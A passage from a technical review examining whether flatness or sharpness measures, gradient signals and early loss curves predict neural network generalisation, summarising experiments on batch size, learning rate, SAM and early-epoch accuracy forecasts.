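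The results also depended strongly on the size of the weight changes used to measure sharpness. For a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, sharpness at a single point, combined with the length of the weight vector, gave a contradiction rate of 49.5%, no better than guessing. Using larger weight changes reduced this to 3.4%. Most studies of early training measure curvature at a single point, with λmax or the Fisher trace. If the same pattern holds early in training, these studies may be using the less informative measure.

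The 2026 study took no measurements early in training, so it cannot show whether early measurements predict generalisation. Each of its analyses also pools networks with different learning rates and batch sizes, so part of the agreement between its measurements and the generalisation gap may come from those settings, as with the 2019 learning-rate coefficients.

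## Experiments where flatter networks do not generalise better

In 2016 Keskar and colleagues trained the same networks with small and large batches, and the large-batch networks were sharper and less accurate. Only batch size differed, so the lower accuracy could have come from sharpness or from another effect of batch size. Later researchers changed sharpness in several other ways, and the flatter networks were often equally accurate or less accurate. Nearly all of them measured sharpness in trained networks, but one experiment also tracked it throughout training, so it is directly relevant to whether early sharpness predicts generalisation.

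### Small and large batches

Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with Adam, each from five random starting points. They used batches of 256 in one set of runs and batches containing a tenth of the training data in the other, which is 5,000 images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each run continued until the loss stopped improving.

To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around the final weights for the highest training loss. Each weight θⱼ could move by up to ε(|θⱼ| + 1), and

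sharpness = 100 × (highest loss in the box − final loss) / (1 + final loss)

With ε = 0.001, a weight of 0 can move by 0.001 and a weight of 1 by 0.002. If the final loss is close to zero, a sharpness of 707 means that changes this small can raise the loss to about 7, compared with a loss of 2.3 for random guessing among ten classes.

| Network and data | Sharpness, batch 256 | Sharpness, large batch | Test accuracy, batch 256 | Test accuracy, large batch |
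|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.2 | 205 | 98.03% | 97.81% |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 29 | 707 | 80.04% | 77.26% |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 8.7 | 925 | 89.24% | 87.26% |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 30 | 259 | 49.58% | 46.45% |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 13 | 422 | 63.08% | 57.81% |

The sixth network, trained on speech, followed the same pattern. Training accuracy was above 98% in every case, so underfitting does not explain the large-batch networks' results.

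The size of the change in sharpness was a poor predictor of the loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, large batches made the deep network 107 times sharper and reduced its accuracy by 2.0 points, while the shallow network became 25 times sharper and lost 2.8 points. When Keskar and colleagues tried a range of batch sizes on the shallow network, accuracy dropped markedly beyond about 500. The rise in sharpness slowed at around the same batch size, which it would not have done if sharpness and accuracy were closely linked.

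### Higher learning rates at two batch sizes

Kaur and colleagues varied the learning rate as well. They trained VGG-11 without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, using plain SGD at a constant rate, and stopped each run at 99% training accuracy. They repeated each setting with five seeds and measured λmax on a subset of the training images.

With batches of 100, increasing the learning rate lowered λmax and improved test accuracy, as expected if flatter minima generalise better. With batches of 5,000, it lowered λmax just as reliably, but test accuracy stopped improving beyond a certain learning rate. At intermediate batch sizes, the results shifted gradually from the first pattern to the second. When Kaur and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smoother activation function, the highest learning rates even reduced test accuracy in large-batch training.

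The large-batch networks were sharper overall, but some had about the same λmax as small-batch networks and were still much less accurate. This counts against the explanation that lower λmax helps only once it is already low.

In the large-batch runs, λmax lay close to 2/η, so measuring it could hardly have improved a forecast that already used the learning rate.

### Equal accuracy at different sharpness

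A second experiment used the linear scaling rule, according to which multiplying the batch size and the learning rate by the same number leaves generalisation roughly unchanged. The reason is that one large step then does about the same as several small ones. Suppose k successive batches of B examples have average gradients g₁, …, g_k. Training at a learning rate η moves the weights by

−η(g₁ + … + g_k)

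A single batch containing all kB examples has the average gradient (g₁ + … + g_k)/k. One step at a learning rate of kη therefore moves the weights by the same amount as k small steps at η, as long as the gradients barely change during those steps. The noise covariance is also the same, because each small step adds η²K/B, for a total of kη²K/B, and the large step adds (kη)²K/(kB) = kη²K/B. The rule breaks down for large batches, because the matching learning rate becomes so high that the gradients change a great deal within the k steps.

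Kaur and colleagues trained networks with different batch sizes and learning rates while keeping the ratio of batch size to learning rate fixed. At a ratio of 20,000, for example, they used batches of 100 with a learning rate of 0.005 and batches of 500 with a learning rate of 0.025. Networks trained at the same ratio reached similar final test accuracy, as the linear scaling rule predicts, but λmax was lower at the higher learning rates. A ResNet-32 without batch normalisation gave the same result.

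They also plotted λmax during training for three pairs at this ratio, with five runs each. Throughout training, λmax tended to be lowest at a learning rate of 0.025 and highest at 0.005. The pairs did not differ in accuracy, so a researcher who compared these runs partway through and expected the flatter ones to generalise better would have been wrong.

The break-even formula described earlier can reproduce this pattern. Its limit on curvature can be rewritten as

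λ ≤ 2(B/η) / (B + c²)

where c² describes how much curvature varies between examples. With B/η = 20,000 and c² = 27, the larger of the two values fitted earlier, the limit is 315 for batches of 100 and 76 for batches of 500. Only when B is much smaller than c² does the limit depend on the ratio alone. In that range, λmax and accuracy might again rise and fall together.

Kaur and colleagues warn that their findings about λmax may not hold for the trace of the Hessian, and the same caution applies to the Fisher trace. In Smith and colleagues' theory, the implicit penalty on gradient noise depends on η/B, which is constant in this experiment. Gradient noise could therefore match accuracy better than λmax does, but Kaur and colleagues did not measure it.

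### Lowering sharpness directly

Foret and colleagues designed sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to find flat solutions. SAM tries to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights, and each update takes two gradient calculations:

1. Compute the batch gradient g_B and move the weights uphill by ρg_B/‖g_B‖.
2. Compute the gradient again at this new point, return to the original weights and take an ordinary step with the second gradient.

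If the loss is close to quadratic, the highest loss within that distance is at most

L + ρ‖∇L‖ + ½ρ²λmax

At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero and the middle term vanishes, so the ideal version of SAM penalises λmax there. The practical version approximates the middle term instead, so it is closely related to the gradient penalties that Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues tested.

Kaur and colleagues trained VGG-11 with SAM at learning rates of 0.005 and 0.05. Raising ρ lowered sharpness (λmax) with both small and large batches, but it improved accuracy only with small ones. With large batches, accuracy sometimes fell. This is stronger evidence than a comparison across learning rates, because sharpness changed while learning rate and batch size stayed fixed.

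SAM may have failed because the gradient it uses contains less noise at larger batch sizes. In the earlier example with ‖g‖² = 1 and Tr(K) = 100, the mean squared norm of the batch gradient is 2 for batches of 100, and half of that is noise. For batches of 5,000 it is 1.02, of which only 0.02 is noise. If SAM's benefit comes from suppressing gradient noise, it would lose most of that benefit with large batches. This explanation fits the results of Novack and colleagues, who recovered much of the accuracy lost in large-batch training by penalising gradients averaged over small groups of images.

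SAM did improve accuracy with both small and large batches when VGG-11 included batch normalisation, though Kaur and colleagues ran that test with only one seed.

λmax also did not consistently predict accuracy with two other techniques, one of which was dropout. Kaur and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, with different dropout probabilities. Probabilities up to 0.2 lowered λmax and slightly improved accuracy. Higher probabilities lowered λmax further but made accuracy worse. For example, at a batch size of 100 and a learning rate of 0.1, a dropout probability of 0.7 gave a flatter but less accurate network than a probability of 0.1.

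Batch normalisation made VGG-11 less accurate at low learning rates and more accurate at high ones, but at most learning rates the networks with and without it were about equally sharp, as measured by λmax. When small-batch training at a low learning rate did produce a difference in sharpness, the networks with batch normalisation were flatter but less accurate.

### Adaptive sharpness in larger networks

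Rescaling the weights can change λmax without changing any prediction, so a better measure might still predict accuracy. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues tested this with adaptive sharpness in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023). The main version measures the largest rise in loss that can result from changing each weight by at most a fraction ρ of its size. An average-case version uses random changes instead.

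Adaptive sharpness still depends on how confident the network is, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also computed it after dividing each image's class scores by their standard deviation, which removes the effect of enlarging all the scores.

The experiments tested a stronger hypothesis, that sharpness correlates closely with generalisation, and a weaker one, that the flattest networks generalise well even if some sharp ones do too. The table gives Kendall's τ between worst-case adaptive sharpness and test error, so a positive value means that sharper networks tended to have higher test error.

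| Networks | Test data | τ, scores normalised | τ, scores not normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers trained from scratch | ImageNet | 0.08 | −0.42 |
| Vision transformers pretrained on a larger image set | ImageNet | −0.48 | −0.10 |
| CLIP models after further training on ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | −0.36 |
| Vision transformers | CIFAR-10 | −0.20 | −0.68 |

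CLIP is a network pretrained on images paired with text. The 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet had test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, so there were large differences to predict. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 networks of each type and kept those with at most 1% training error.

None of these settings supported either hypothesis. The correlation also depended heavily on the definition of sharpness. For the transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, average-case sharpness with normalised scores gave τ between 0.42 and 0.46. Without normalisation, it gave values from −0.55 to 0.13, depending on the size of the weight changes. A researcher who chose the definition after seeing the accuracies could have reported a moderate correlation in either direction.

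A simple regression model shows why no single definition of sharpness works everywhere. Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, and each weight is the product of two trainable numbers. With a suitable scaling, average-case sharpness at a minimum is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness is the largest absolute value. The weight vector (2, 0, 0, 0) is flatter than (1, 1, 1, 1) on average, with a sharpness of 2 compared with 4, but sharper in the worst case, with 2 compared with 1. Average-case sharpness is the more useful guide to generalisation if only a few inputs affect the label, while worst-case sharpness is more useful if all of them matter about equally.

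### The learning rate and shifted data

Among the CIFAR-10 networks, those trained with higher learning rates had lower adaptive sharpness, especially when augmentation and mixup were the same. Adaptive sharpness therefore varies with the learning rate as λmax does, even though it avoids the rescaling problem. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that sharpness is a better indicator of training settings such as the learning rate than of generalisation.

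The expected correlation was reversed in an experiment with CLIP models. Andriushchenko and colleagues took 72 models, 71 of which had been trained further on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings, and tested them on images unlike the training photographs. The sharper models tended to make fewer errors. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other artistic renditions, the correlation τ between sharpness and error was −0.39 with normalised scores and −0.51 without. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, it was −0.41 and −0.58.

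The learning rate is a plausible explanation. CLIP was trained on a dataset much larger than ImageNet and learned features that work on many kinds of images. A high learning rate in the further training changes those features more, which reduces accuracy on unusual images, and it also makes the network flatter. When researchers train a ResNet from random weights, a high learning rate also makes the network flatter but often improves accuracy, so flatter networks tend to be more accurate, the reverse of the correlation in CLIP.

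### Runs that differ only in their seed

In one test, Andriushchenko and colleagues ruled out the learning rate as an explanation by comparing 50 copies of BERT, a language model, that differed only in the random starting weights of the classifier and the order of the training examples. Each copy had been trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

Worst-case adaptive sharpness was almost unrelated to error on ordinary test sentences, with τ between −0.11 and 0.05. The copies had very similar accuracy on these sentences, so there was little variation to predict. Error varied much more on sentences built to expose simple shortcuts, ranging from 45% to 95% on one subset, but worst-case sharpness still predicted it poorly, with τ between −0.09 and −0.24.

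Average-case sharpness gave stronger correlations against the flat-minima hypothesis, with sharper models tending to have lower error. On the same subset, τ reached −0.58 for one definition, and on ordinary test sentences it reached −0.37. If sharpness and error were unrelated, τ for 50 models would have a standard deviation of about 0.10, so chance is unlikely to explain −0.58, even allowing for the dozen definitions tried.

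This test compares runs with identical settings, which the early Fisher-trace experiments did not do. It suggests that sharpness can provide information about generalisation beyond what the settings provide. But the networks classified text and started from pretrained weights, and sharpness was measured at the end of training. Sharper networks also tended to generalise better, which is the opposite of the usual expectation.

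### Sharpness alongside other properties

Sharpness may matter together with another property that changes at the same time. Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2026) examined one such property, the size of the weights, in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*. In their basic experiment, they trained small fully connected networks on 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, using the full training set at every step. They varied the learning rate between runs, but started every run from the same weights and stopped it at the same training loss.

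When the learning rate η was below a critical value, the final sharpness and weight norm barely changed with η. The critical value is approximately 2/s, where s is the highest sharpness that training with infinitely small steps would reach. Above it, sharpness fell in proportion to 1/η, while the weight norm generally rose. Convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers showed the same trade-off.

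For MNIST with squared loss, test loss was lowest at an intermediate learning rate and rose on either side. This pattern was weaker for CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and absent for CIFAR-10 with squared loss. The smallest weight norms never gave the lowest test loss, and the lowest sharpness did not always give it.

Matveev and colleagues explain the U-shape with a model small enough to solve by hand. It outputs w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂ and is trained on a single example. Suppose the correct rule is x₁ + x₂ and the example is x = (1, 4), with label 5. Many choices of w₁² and w₂² fit this example perfectly. For these, λmax under the loss ½(output − label)² is 4(w₁²x₁² + w₂²x₂²).

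| Solution | w₁², w₂² | Squared weight norm | λmax | Mean squared error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest norm | 0, 1.25 | 1.25 | 80 | 1.06 |
| Correct rule | 1, 1 | 2 | 68 | 0 |
| Lowest sharpness | 5, 0 | 5 | 20 | 17 |

The values in the last column hold if new inputs are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Reducing sharpness from 80 to 68 removes the error, and reducing it further makes the error much larger. Forecasting from sharpness would therefore require knowing the best value, which depends on the data. In the neural network experiments the learning rate controlled both sharpness and norm, so measuring them might add little to a forecast that already uses the learning rate.

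MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023), in *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*, relate sharpness to a different quantity, the norm of the network's input–output Jacobian. The Jacobian lists how each output changes when each pixel changes, and its norm is the largest change in the outputs per unit change in the image. A network with a small Jacobian norm should give similar outputs for similar images, including new images close to the training ones. The largest eigenvalues of the Hessian depend partly on the same derivatives between layers, so training that lowers sharpness should often lower the Jacobian norm too. MacDonald and colleagues argue that flatness improves generalisation only when the Jacobian norm also falls.

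In one experiment, ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with several constant learning rates and batch sizes, using five runs per setting. Higher learning rates typically reduced sharpness, the Jacobian norm and the generalisation gap in cross-entropy. At the lower learning rates, larger batches typically increased all three. At the highest learning rate, larger batches increased the gap but reduced the Jacobian norm, so the Jacobian norm also failed to track the gap there.

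MacDonald and colleagues also tested label smoothing, data augmentation, mixup and SAM. All four initially lowered the Jacobian norm, but only SAM lowered sharpness. Across the four, the generalisation gap followed the Jacobian norm more closely than sharpness. In the sweeps over learning rate and batch size, both measures changed with the settings, so the fact that they tracked the gap does not show that either would improve a forecast of it. They also took these measurements at the end of training.

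### Regularised networks that are sharper

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that regularisation makes otherwise matched networks sharper, and it also compares their accuracy. Its sharpness measures are designed to be unaffected by rescaling. The Fisher–Rao norm reflects how the loss responds when all the weights grow by the same proportion. Relative Flatness, which is higher for sharper networks despite its name, combines the curvature of the loss in the final layer with the size of that layer's weights.

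The table gives averages over ten seeds for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy is the sum of the reported test accuracy and generalisation gap.

| Training | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative Flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 72.0% | 100% | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 100% | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 100% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 100% | 0.127 | 89 |
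| Augmentation | 88.6% | 99.0% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 97.7% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The flattest networks were the least accurate, and the sharpest were the most accurate. The study suggests that regularised networks may learn more tightly constrained functions, and that sharpness reflects the function a network has learned. In a separate experiment, small networks trained to separate two rings of points were sharper when the rings were closer together, although all of them classified every test point correctly.

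Confidence is another likely cause of the large differences in the table, since curvature shrinks as a network's predictions on its training images become more confident. Augmentation prevents much of this increase in confidence by making the images harder to fit. The comparison also trained each network for the same number of epochs rather than to the same training loss, so confidence could differ widely between networks.

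Confidence may also help explain why SAM raised sharpness here but lowered it in Kaur and colleagues' experiments, which used λmax and stopped at 99% training accuracy. On TinyImageNet the results were more mixed. SAM alone lowered the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.479 to 0.427 and raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7%, while augmentation alone raised the norm to 25.9 and accuracy to only 50.8%.

### Replies in defence of sharpness

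Sharpness may still help predict generalisation among networks trained in similar ways. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiments, sharpness correlated strongly with test error among networks with the same augmentation and mixup settings. The correlation broke down only when they pooled networks with different settings. In the function-centric study, flatness was also strongly linked to a small generalisation gap among the unregularised networks.

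Learning rate could account for much of this agreement between sharpness and generalisation. Both learning rate and the strength of SAM varied within each ResNet-18 group, and a higher learning rate reduced sharpness. The unregularised networks also included two learning rates and two batch sizes. Kaur and colleagues' small-batch SAM runs are better evidence in defence of sharpness, because sharpness (λmax) fell and accuracy rose at a fixed learning rate and batch size. But the experimenter already knows the strength of SAM in those runs, so measuring sharpness may not improve the prediction. The vision transformers on CIFAR-10 showed no strong positive correlation even within groups.

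Another reply is that curvature at a single point misses what happens further away. The 2026 two-factor study described earlier found that larger weight changes could make sharpness far more informative when combined with complexity. Andriushchenko and colleagues' results for ResNet-18 support this only in part:

| Largest change in each weight | τ, scores not normalised | τ, scores normalised |
|---|---|---|
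| 0.1% | −0.36 | 0.30 |
| 0.2% | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| 0.4% | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.8% | 0.26 | −0.04 |

Larger changes made a negative correlation positive for unnormalised scores, but removed the correlation for normalised ones. No single size of change worked best for both.

Defenders of flatness can also cite experiments that manipulate it directly. According to the function-centric study, Han and colleagues did this for grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later begins to generalise. When they prevented the usual fall in Relative Flatness, networks stayed in the memorisation phase. Flatness may therefore be necessary for some changes during training, even if it does not reliably show which finished networks generalise better.

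### From trained networks to the first epochs

Learning rate and sharpness are also linked early in training, at least once runs are close to their stability limits. Kaur and colleagues show this directly in their curves for runs with equal final accuracy, though they do not report a separate result for the first few epochs.

The effects of confidence apply less to early training. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues measured the Fisher trace on CIFAR-10 at a training loss of 1.2, when a network is still unsure about many images. Its curvature has not yet undergone the collapse that makes unregularised networks look so flat at the end of training. The reversal in the function-centric study may therefore be much weaker or absent early in training.

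Andriushchenko and colleagues show that worst-case sharpness over a small distance measures curvature only near a minimum. Elsewhere, including early in training, it mostly measures the gradient norm. For example, with a gradient norm of 1, a λmax of 20 and a distance of 0.01, the gradient can raise the loss by 0.01, while curvature adds at most 0.001.

To test how long the benefit of starting with small batches lasts, Keskar and colleagues trained a network with batches of 256, saved it after every epoch and continued training each saved copy with large batches for 100 epochs. Copies trained with small batches for only a few epochs stayed sharp and became no more accurate than networks trained with large batches throughout. By contrast, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues found a lasting difference in curvature after 20 epochs under different settings. The first few epochs may therefore predict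 the outcome mainly because a run usually keeps the same learning rate and batch size afterwards.

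## Forecasting final accuracy from the first five epochs

A forecast of a run's final accuracy can save computing time even if the quantity it is based on doesn't cause good generalisation. In August 2026 Naik and colleagues trained 23,788 image classifiers for up to 15 epochs each to test how well the first five epochs predict final accuracy, and whether gradient and weight measurements improve on the loss curve. They did not measure sharpness or the Fisher trace.

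### The runs

Naik and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network and a fully connected network with two hidden layers. They trained each on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, with about 4,000 runs for each of the six combinations. They varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and use of batch normalisation between runs, but kept them fixed during each run.

Five epochs are a third of training in these runs. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues measured the Fisher trace on CIFAR-10 within the first 4% of training, so "early" covers a much smaller share of training in their study.

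A run counted as a failure if its loss diverged or it finished below an accuracy threshold fixed in advance. The threshold for ResNet-18 was 45% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on the easier Fashion-MNIST. After a first round of broadly random configurations, the researchers fitted a simple model of the probability of failure. In a second round, they drew about half of the configurations mainly from the region where that probability was near 50%. Otherwise, most runs might have been obvious successes or failures, which are easy to forecast.

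Naik and colleagues set aside 20% of the configurations and used them only for the final test. None of these was identical to a configuration used to build the forecasts, but many were probably very similar to one, because the second round packed so many runs into a small region. They acknowledge that this may have made forecasting easier.

### The gradient and weight signals

The gradient signal-to-noise ratio measures how consistently the gradient points the same way from batch to batch. Before training, the program picks up to 200,000 weights at random. During each epoch it records the gradient of the loss with respect to each of these weights on the first 40 batches, or on all of them if there are fewer. If mᵢ is the mean of the recorded values for weight i and sᵢ is their standard deviation, then

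signal-to-noise ratio = average over the chosen weights of |mᵢ| / sᵢ

Weight-norm growth compares the length of the weight vector after epoch e with its length before training:

growth = (‖θₑ‖ − ‖θ₀‖) / ‖θ₀‖

Both signals depend on the training settings by construction. Sampling noise in a batch gradient shrinks as 1/√B, where B is the batch size, so quadrupling B can double the signal-to-noise ratio at the same weights. Weight decay shortens the weight vector directly. With a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.01, it multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step. If the loss gradient were zero, this would shrink the vector by 32% over an epoch of 391 steps.

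### How accurate the forecasts were

The main forecasting method was gradient-boosted trees, which sum the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The inputs were the training loss, the training accuracy, the two signals and the four settings. From the second epoch, they also included the share of inactive units near the network's output.

R² is the share of the variance in final accuracy that a forecast explains. A perfect forecast has an R² of 1, and predicting the average accuracy for every run gives 0. The table shows results on the reserved configurations.

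| Network and data | R² after 1 epoch | R² after 5 epochs | Mean error after 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.941 | 0.964 | 3.2 points |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.899 | 0.956 | 3.5 points |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 0.974 | 0.990 | 1.0 points |
| ResNet-18, Fashion-MNIST | 0.844 | 0.923 | 3.8 points |
| Small convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 0.877 | 0.948 | 2.9 points |
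| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 0.915 | 0.982 | 1.6 points |

The largest forecast errors for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 came from runs that learned at a moderate pace for five epochs and then stalled or fell towards chance accuracy. A separate forecast of which runs would fail missed 19 of the 289 failures among the reserved runs.

### How failed runs raise R²

A third of the ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10 finished training with less than 45% accuracy. Another 3% diverged and have no final accuracy, so the accuracy forecasts exclude them. The reported errors and R² imply that final accuracy had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, which is far larger than the differences between sensible configurations.

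Suppose the failed runs averaged 15% accuracy and the others 75%. A forecast that only separated the two groups, and predicted the group average for each run, would have an R² of about 0.91. In a search where accuracy had a standard deviation of 5 points, a forecast with a root-mean-square error of 3 points would have an R² of only 0.64.

However, the forecasts did more than detect failures. Their ranking of the ResNet-18 runs had a correlation of 0.98 with the true ranking, whereas a forecast that separated failures from successes perfectly but ordered the runs within each group at random would have a correlation of about 0.68.

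### What the signals add to the settings

To see which inputs mattered, Naik and colleagues repeated the forecasts with different sets of inputs. These are the approximate mean errors for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after five epochs:

| Inputs | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Loss and accuracy curves | 7.5 points |
| Curves and the two signals | 4.9 points |
| Curves and the four settings | 4.0 points |

Adding the signals to the curves raised R² by 0.060 (95% interval 0.052 to 0.069). The gain was statistically distinguishable from zero for all six combinations of network and dataset, and was smallest, at 0.0046, for the fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST.

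Naik and colleagues left the learning rate, batch size and weight decay out of this comparison to isolate the contribution of the signals, but omitting these settings does not control for them. The signals may improve the forecast only because they reflect the settings more clearly than the curves do. Knowing the settings exactly reduced the error by 3.5 points, so imperfect information about them could account for the whole 2.6-point gain from the signals.

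Another result from Naik and colleagues fits this explanation. They shuffled the values of one input at a time among the runs and recorded how much the forecast worsened. Shuffling weight-norm growth or the latest signal-to-noise ratio worsened it more than shuffling most of the loss measurements, while shuffling the learning rate or batch size had little effect. They suggest that the other inputs already contained most of the information in those two settings.

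The signals' incremental predictive value is how much they improve predictions that already use both the curves and the settings, and the paper gives no figure for this. The nearest available comparison is between an error of 4.0 points with curves and settings and 3.2 points in the final test. The 0.8-point difference is only a rough guide, because the final test used different runs, included the measurement of inactive units and summarised each curve in more detail. Naik and colleagues write in their discussion that the signals still help once the settings are included, but they cite the comparison without the settings.

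Even a clear gain in that comparison would have two possible explanations. The signals might distinguish between runs with the same settings, or they might help the forecasting program learn how settings combine to cause failure, which is hard to work out from a few thousand examples. For instance, weight-norm growth could show directly that a learning rate is too high for a particular batch size and weight decay. The second effect would be useful, but it would not help to choose between two runs with the same settings.

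Repeating configurations with new seeds would separate the two explanations. The study did not do this deliberately, but it produced some repeats by accident when 200 ResNet-18 runs on Fashion-MNIST appeared in two sets of records. In 160 cases the two records differed, as if the same configuration had run twice with small numerical differences. These cases were concentrated near the boundary between success and failure. Naik and colleagues removed one set as duplicates, but the pairs could have supported a small test of whether the signals predict different outcomes from the same settings.

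### Using a forecast on another network or dataset

Forecasts built on one convolutional network worked well for the other on the same dataset, with rank correlations of at least 0.89 between predicted and actual accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the correlation fell to 0.60 when the researchers applied the ResNet-18 forecast to the fully connected network, although it was 0.86 in the opposite direction. There was no comparable drop on Fashion-MNIST, and the researchers have not confirmed an explanation for the drop on CIFAR-10.

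Changing the dataset caused much larger errors. The forecast built on ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10 was off by 31 points on average when applied to the same network on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 3.8 points for a forecast built on Fashion-MNIST runs. Much of the error came from the difference in difficulty, since median accuracy was 67% on CIFAR-10 and 89% on Fashion-MNIST. The rank correlation was 0.52, so the forecast only partly predicted the order of the runs.

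These forecasts also used the four settings. A rule such as "very high learning rates fail" can apply to several networks and datasets, so successful transfer does not show that the gradient signals relate to final accuracy in the same way in each.

### Forecasts from the loss curve

A simple forecast needs only the training losses that the program computes anyway. Ru, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *Speedy Performance Estimation for Neural Architecture Search*, add them up:

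training-speed estimate = Σₜ (average batch loss during epoch t)

The sum runs from the first epoch to the current one, and a lower value means faster learning. One variant gives more weight to recent epochs, and another uses only the latest epoch.

Ru and colleagues used the estimates to rank thousands of architectures by final test accuracy. During the first half of training, the two variants ranked them better than early validation accuracy, which is measured on images held out to monitor training. Scores from untrained networks were competitive at first but fell behind after six or seven epochs. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) suggests that validation accuracy fluctuates from epoch to epoch, while a sum over many batches averages out much of this noise.

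All the architectures in each comparison used the same learning rate and batch size. Ru and colleagues leave comparisons across different learning rates and batch sizes to future work, and the estimate could easily be misleading there. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the network with the low learning rate was ahead until the learning rates dropped, but finished behind. Jiang and colleagues found the opposite tendency, with networks that trained more slowly having smaller generalisation gaps.

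Naik and colleagues' curves include training loss and training accuracy but not validation accuracy. Someone who monitors validation accuracy can already make a better forecast, so the gradient signals might add less. In *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) trained 1,560 small networks to approximate mathematical functions, for up to 240 epochs, and forecast each network's final error from its training history. After 12 epochs, their compact history model had a 30% lower forecasting error than assuming that the current validation error would not change. After 48 epochs, the two methods were almost equally accurate. These were not image classifiers, but the result suggests that a new signal should have to forecast final performance better than the current validation error does, at every epoch where someone might use it.

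### Other gradient signals

Gradient disparity is the distance between the gradients of two batches, ‖g₁ − g₂‖. *Disparity Between Batches as a Signal for Early Stopping* (Forouzesh and Thiran, 2021) proposes it as a sign of overfitting, because a step that suits one batch but not another may be fitting details that the two do not share. For independent batches of size B, subtracting the gradients cancels the full gradient, and the mean squared distance is 2Tr(K)/B, where K is the covariance of the per-example gradients. Gradient disparity therefore measures gradient noise, although Forouzesh and Thiran first rescale the losses to make different stages of training comparable.

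Disparity worked well for deciding when to stop training if there was very little data. With only 256 MNIST images, stopping when disparity had risen five times gave 79% test accuracy, compared with 63% for five-fold cross-validation, which trains each network on only four fifths of the images. Disparity also rose with the share of wrong labels, even early in training.

The evidence for comparing configurations is weaker. Among networks trained with different batch sizes on part of CIFAR-10, normalised disparity had a correlation of 0.89 with test error. Forouzesh and Thiran stopped these runs when the training loss fell below 0.01, so this was not an early forecast. The differences in batch size alone could also explain the correlation.

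Gradient-weight alignment uses the direction of the gradient and ignores its length. For each training example, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025), in *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, calculate the cosine of the angle between the negative gradient and the weights of the last layer:

alignment = −gᵢ·w / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖w‖)

A value of 1 means a step on that example would lengthen the weight vector without turning it. The full measure averages the alignments and divides by a term that grows when a few examples have extreme values.

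A vision transformer reached 81.6% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the researchers used alignment to decide when to stop training, against 81.1% when they held out 10% of the data for validation. A ConvNeXt network did slightly worse with alignment, at 89.7% against 89.9%. These differences are smaller than the ranges across three runs. The same experiments cast doubt on gradient disparity, because one of its stopping rules consistently stopped training too early and the other usually did not trigger.

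Hölzl and colleagues also report a strong correlation between a run's highest alignment and its final test accuracy. But the runs differed in how many training labels were wrong, which directly affects both quantities. The highest alignment may also occur late in training, so this result does not test whether alignment in the early epochs predicts final accuracy across learning rates or batch sizes.

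The gradient norm of the last layer is cheaper still, because it needs just one batch and no gradients for the earlier layers. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Model-Centric Diagnostics*, calculate it as

‖(1/B)(P − Y)Zᵀ‖

where P contains the predicted probabilities, Y the correct labels and Z the inputs to the last layer. The norm is small when the network assigns high probability to the correct labels, so it partly measures how well the network already fits the batch.

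Across 25 ImageNet classifiers, a version of the gradient norm scaled by the size of Z had a correlation of −0.85 with accuracy. Within a family of five ResNets, a version scaled by the last layer's weights had a correlation of −0.97. Most of these comparisons are between finished networks of different designs, so they show that the norm can help identify a good network, which is easier than forecasting a run's final accuracy.

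The norm was less successful at choosing the best moment within a run. With one set of smoothing options for seven architectures, the chosen networks were on average 4.2 points less accurate than the best ones from late in the same runs. Tuning the options for each architecture reduced the gap to 1.1 points, but this requires knowing which choices worked. In image-generating diffusion models, the relationship reversed, and larger norms accompanied better images. Wu and Summa call rankings across families unreliable and describe their experiments as illustrative. They have not studied sensitivity to the training batch size.

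### How much seeds differ

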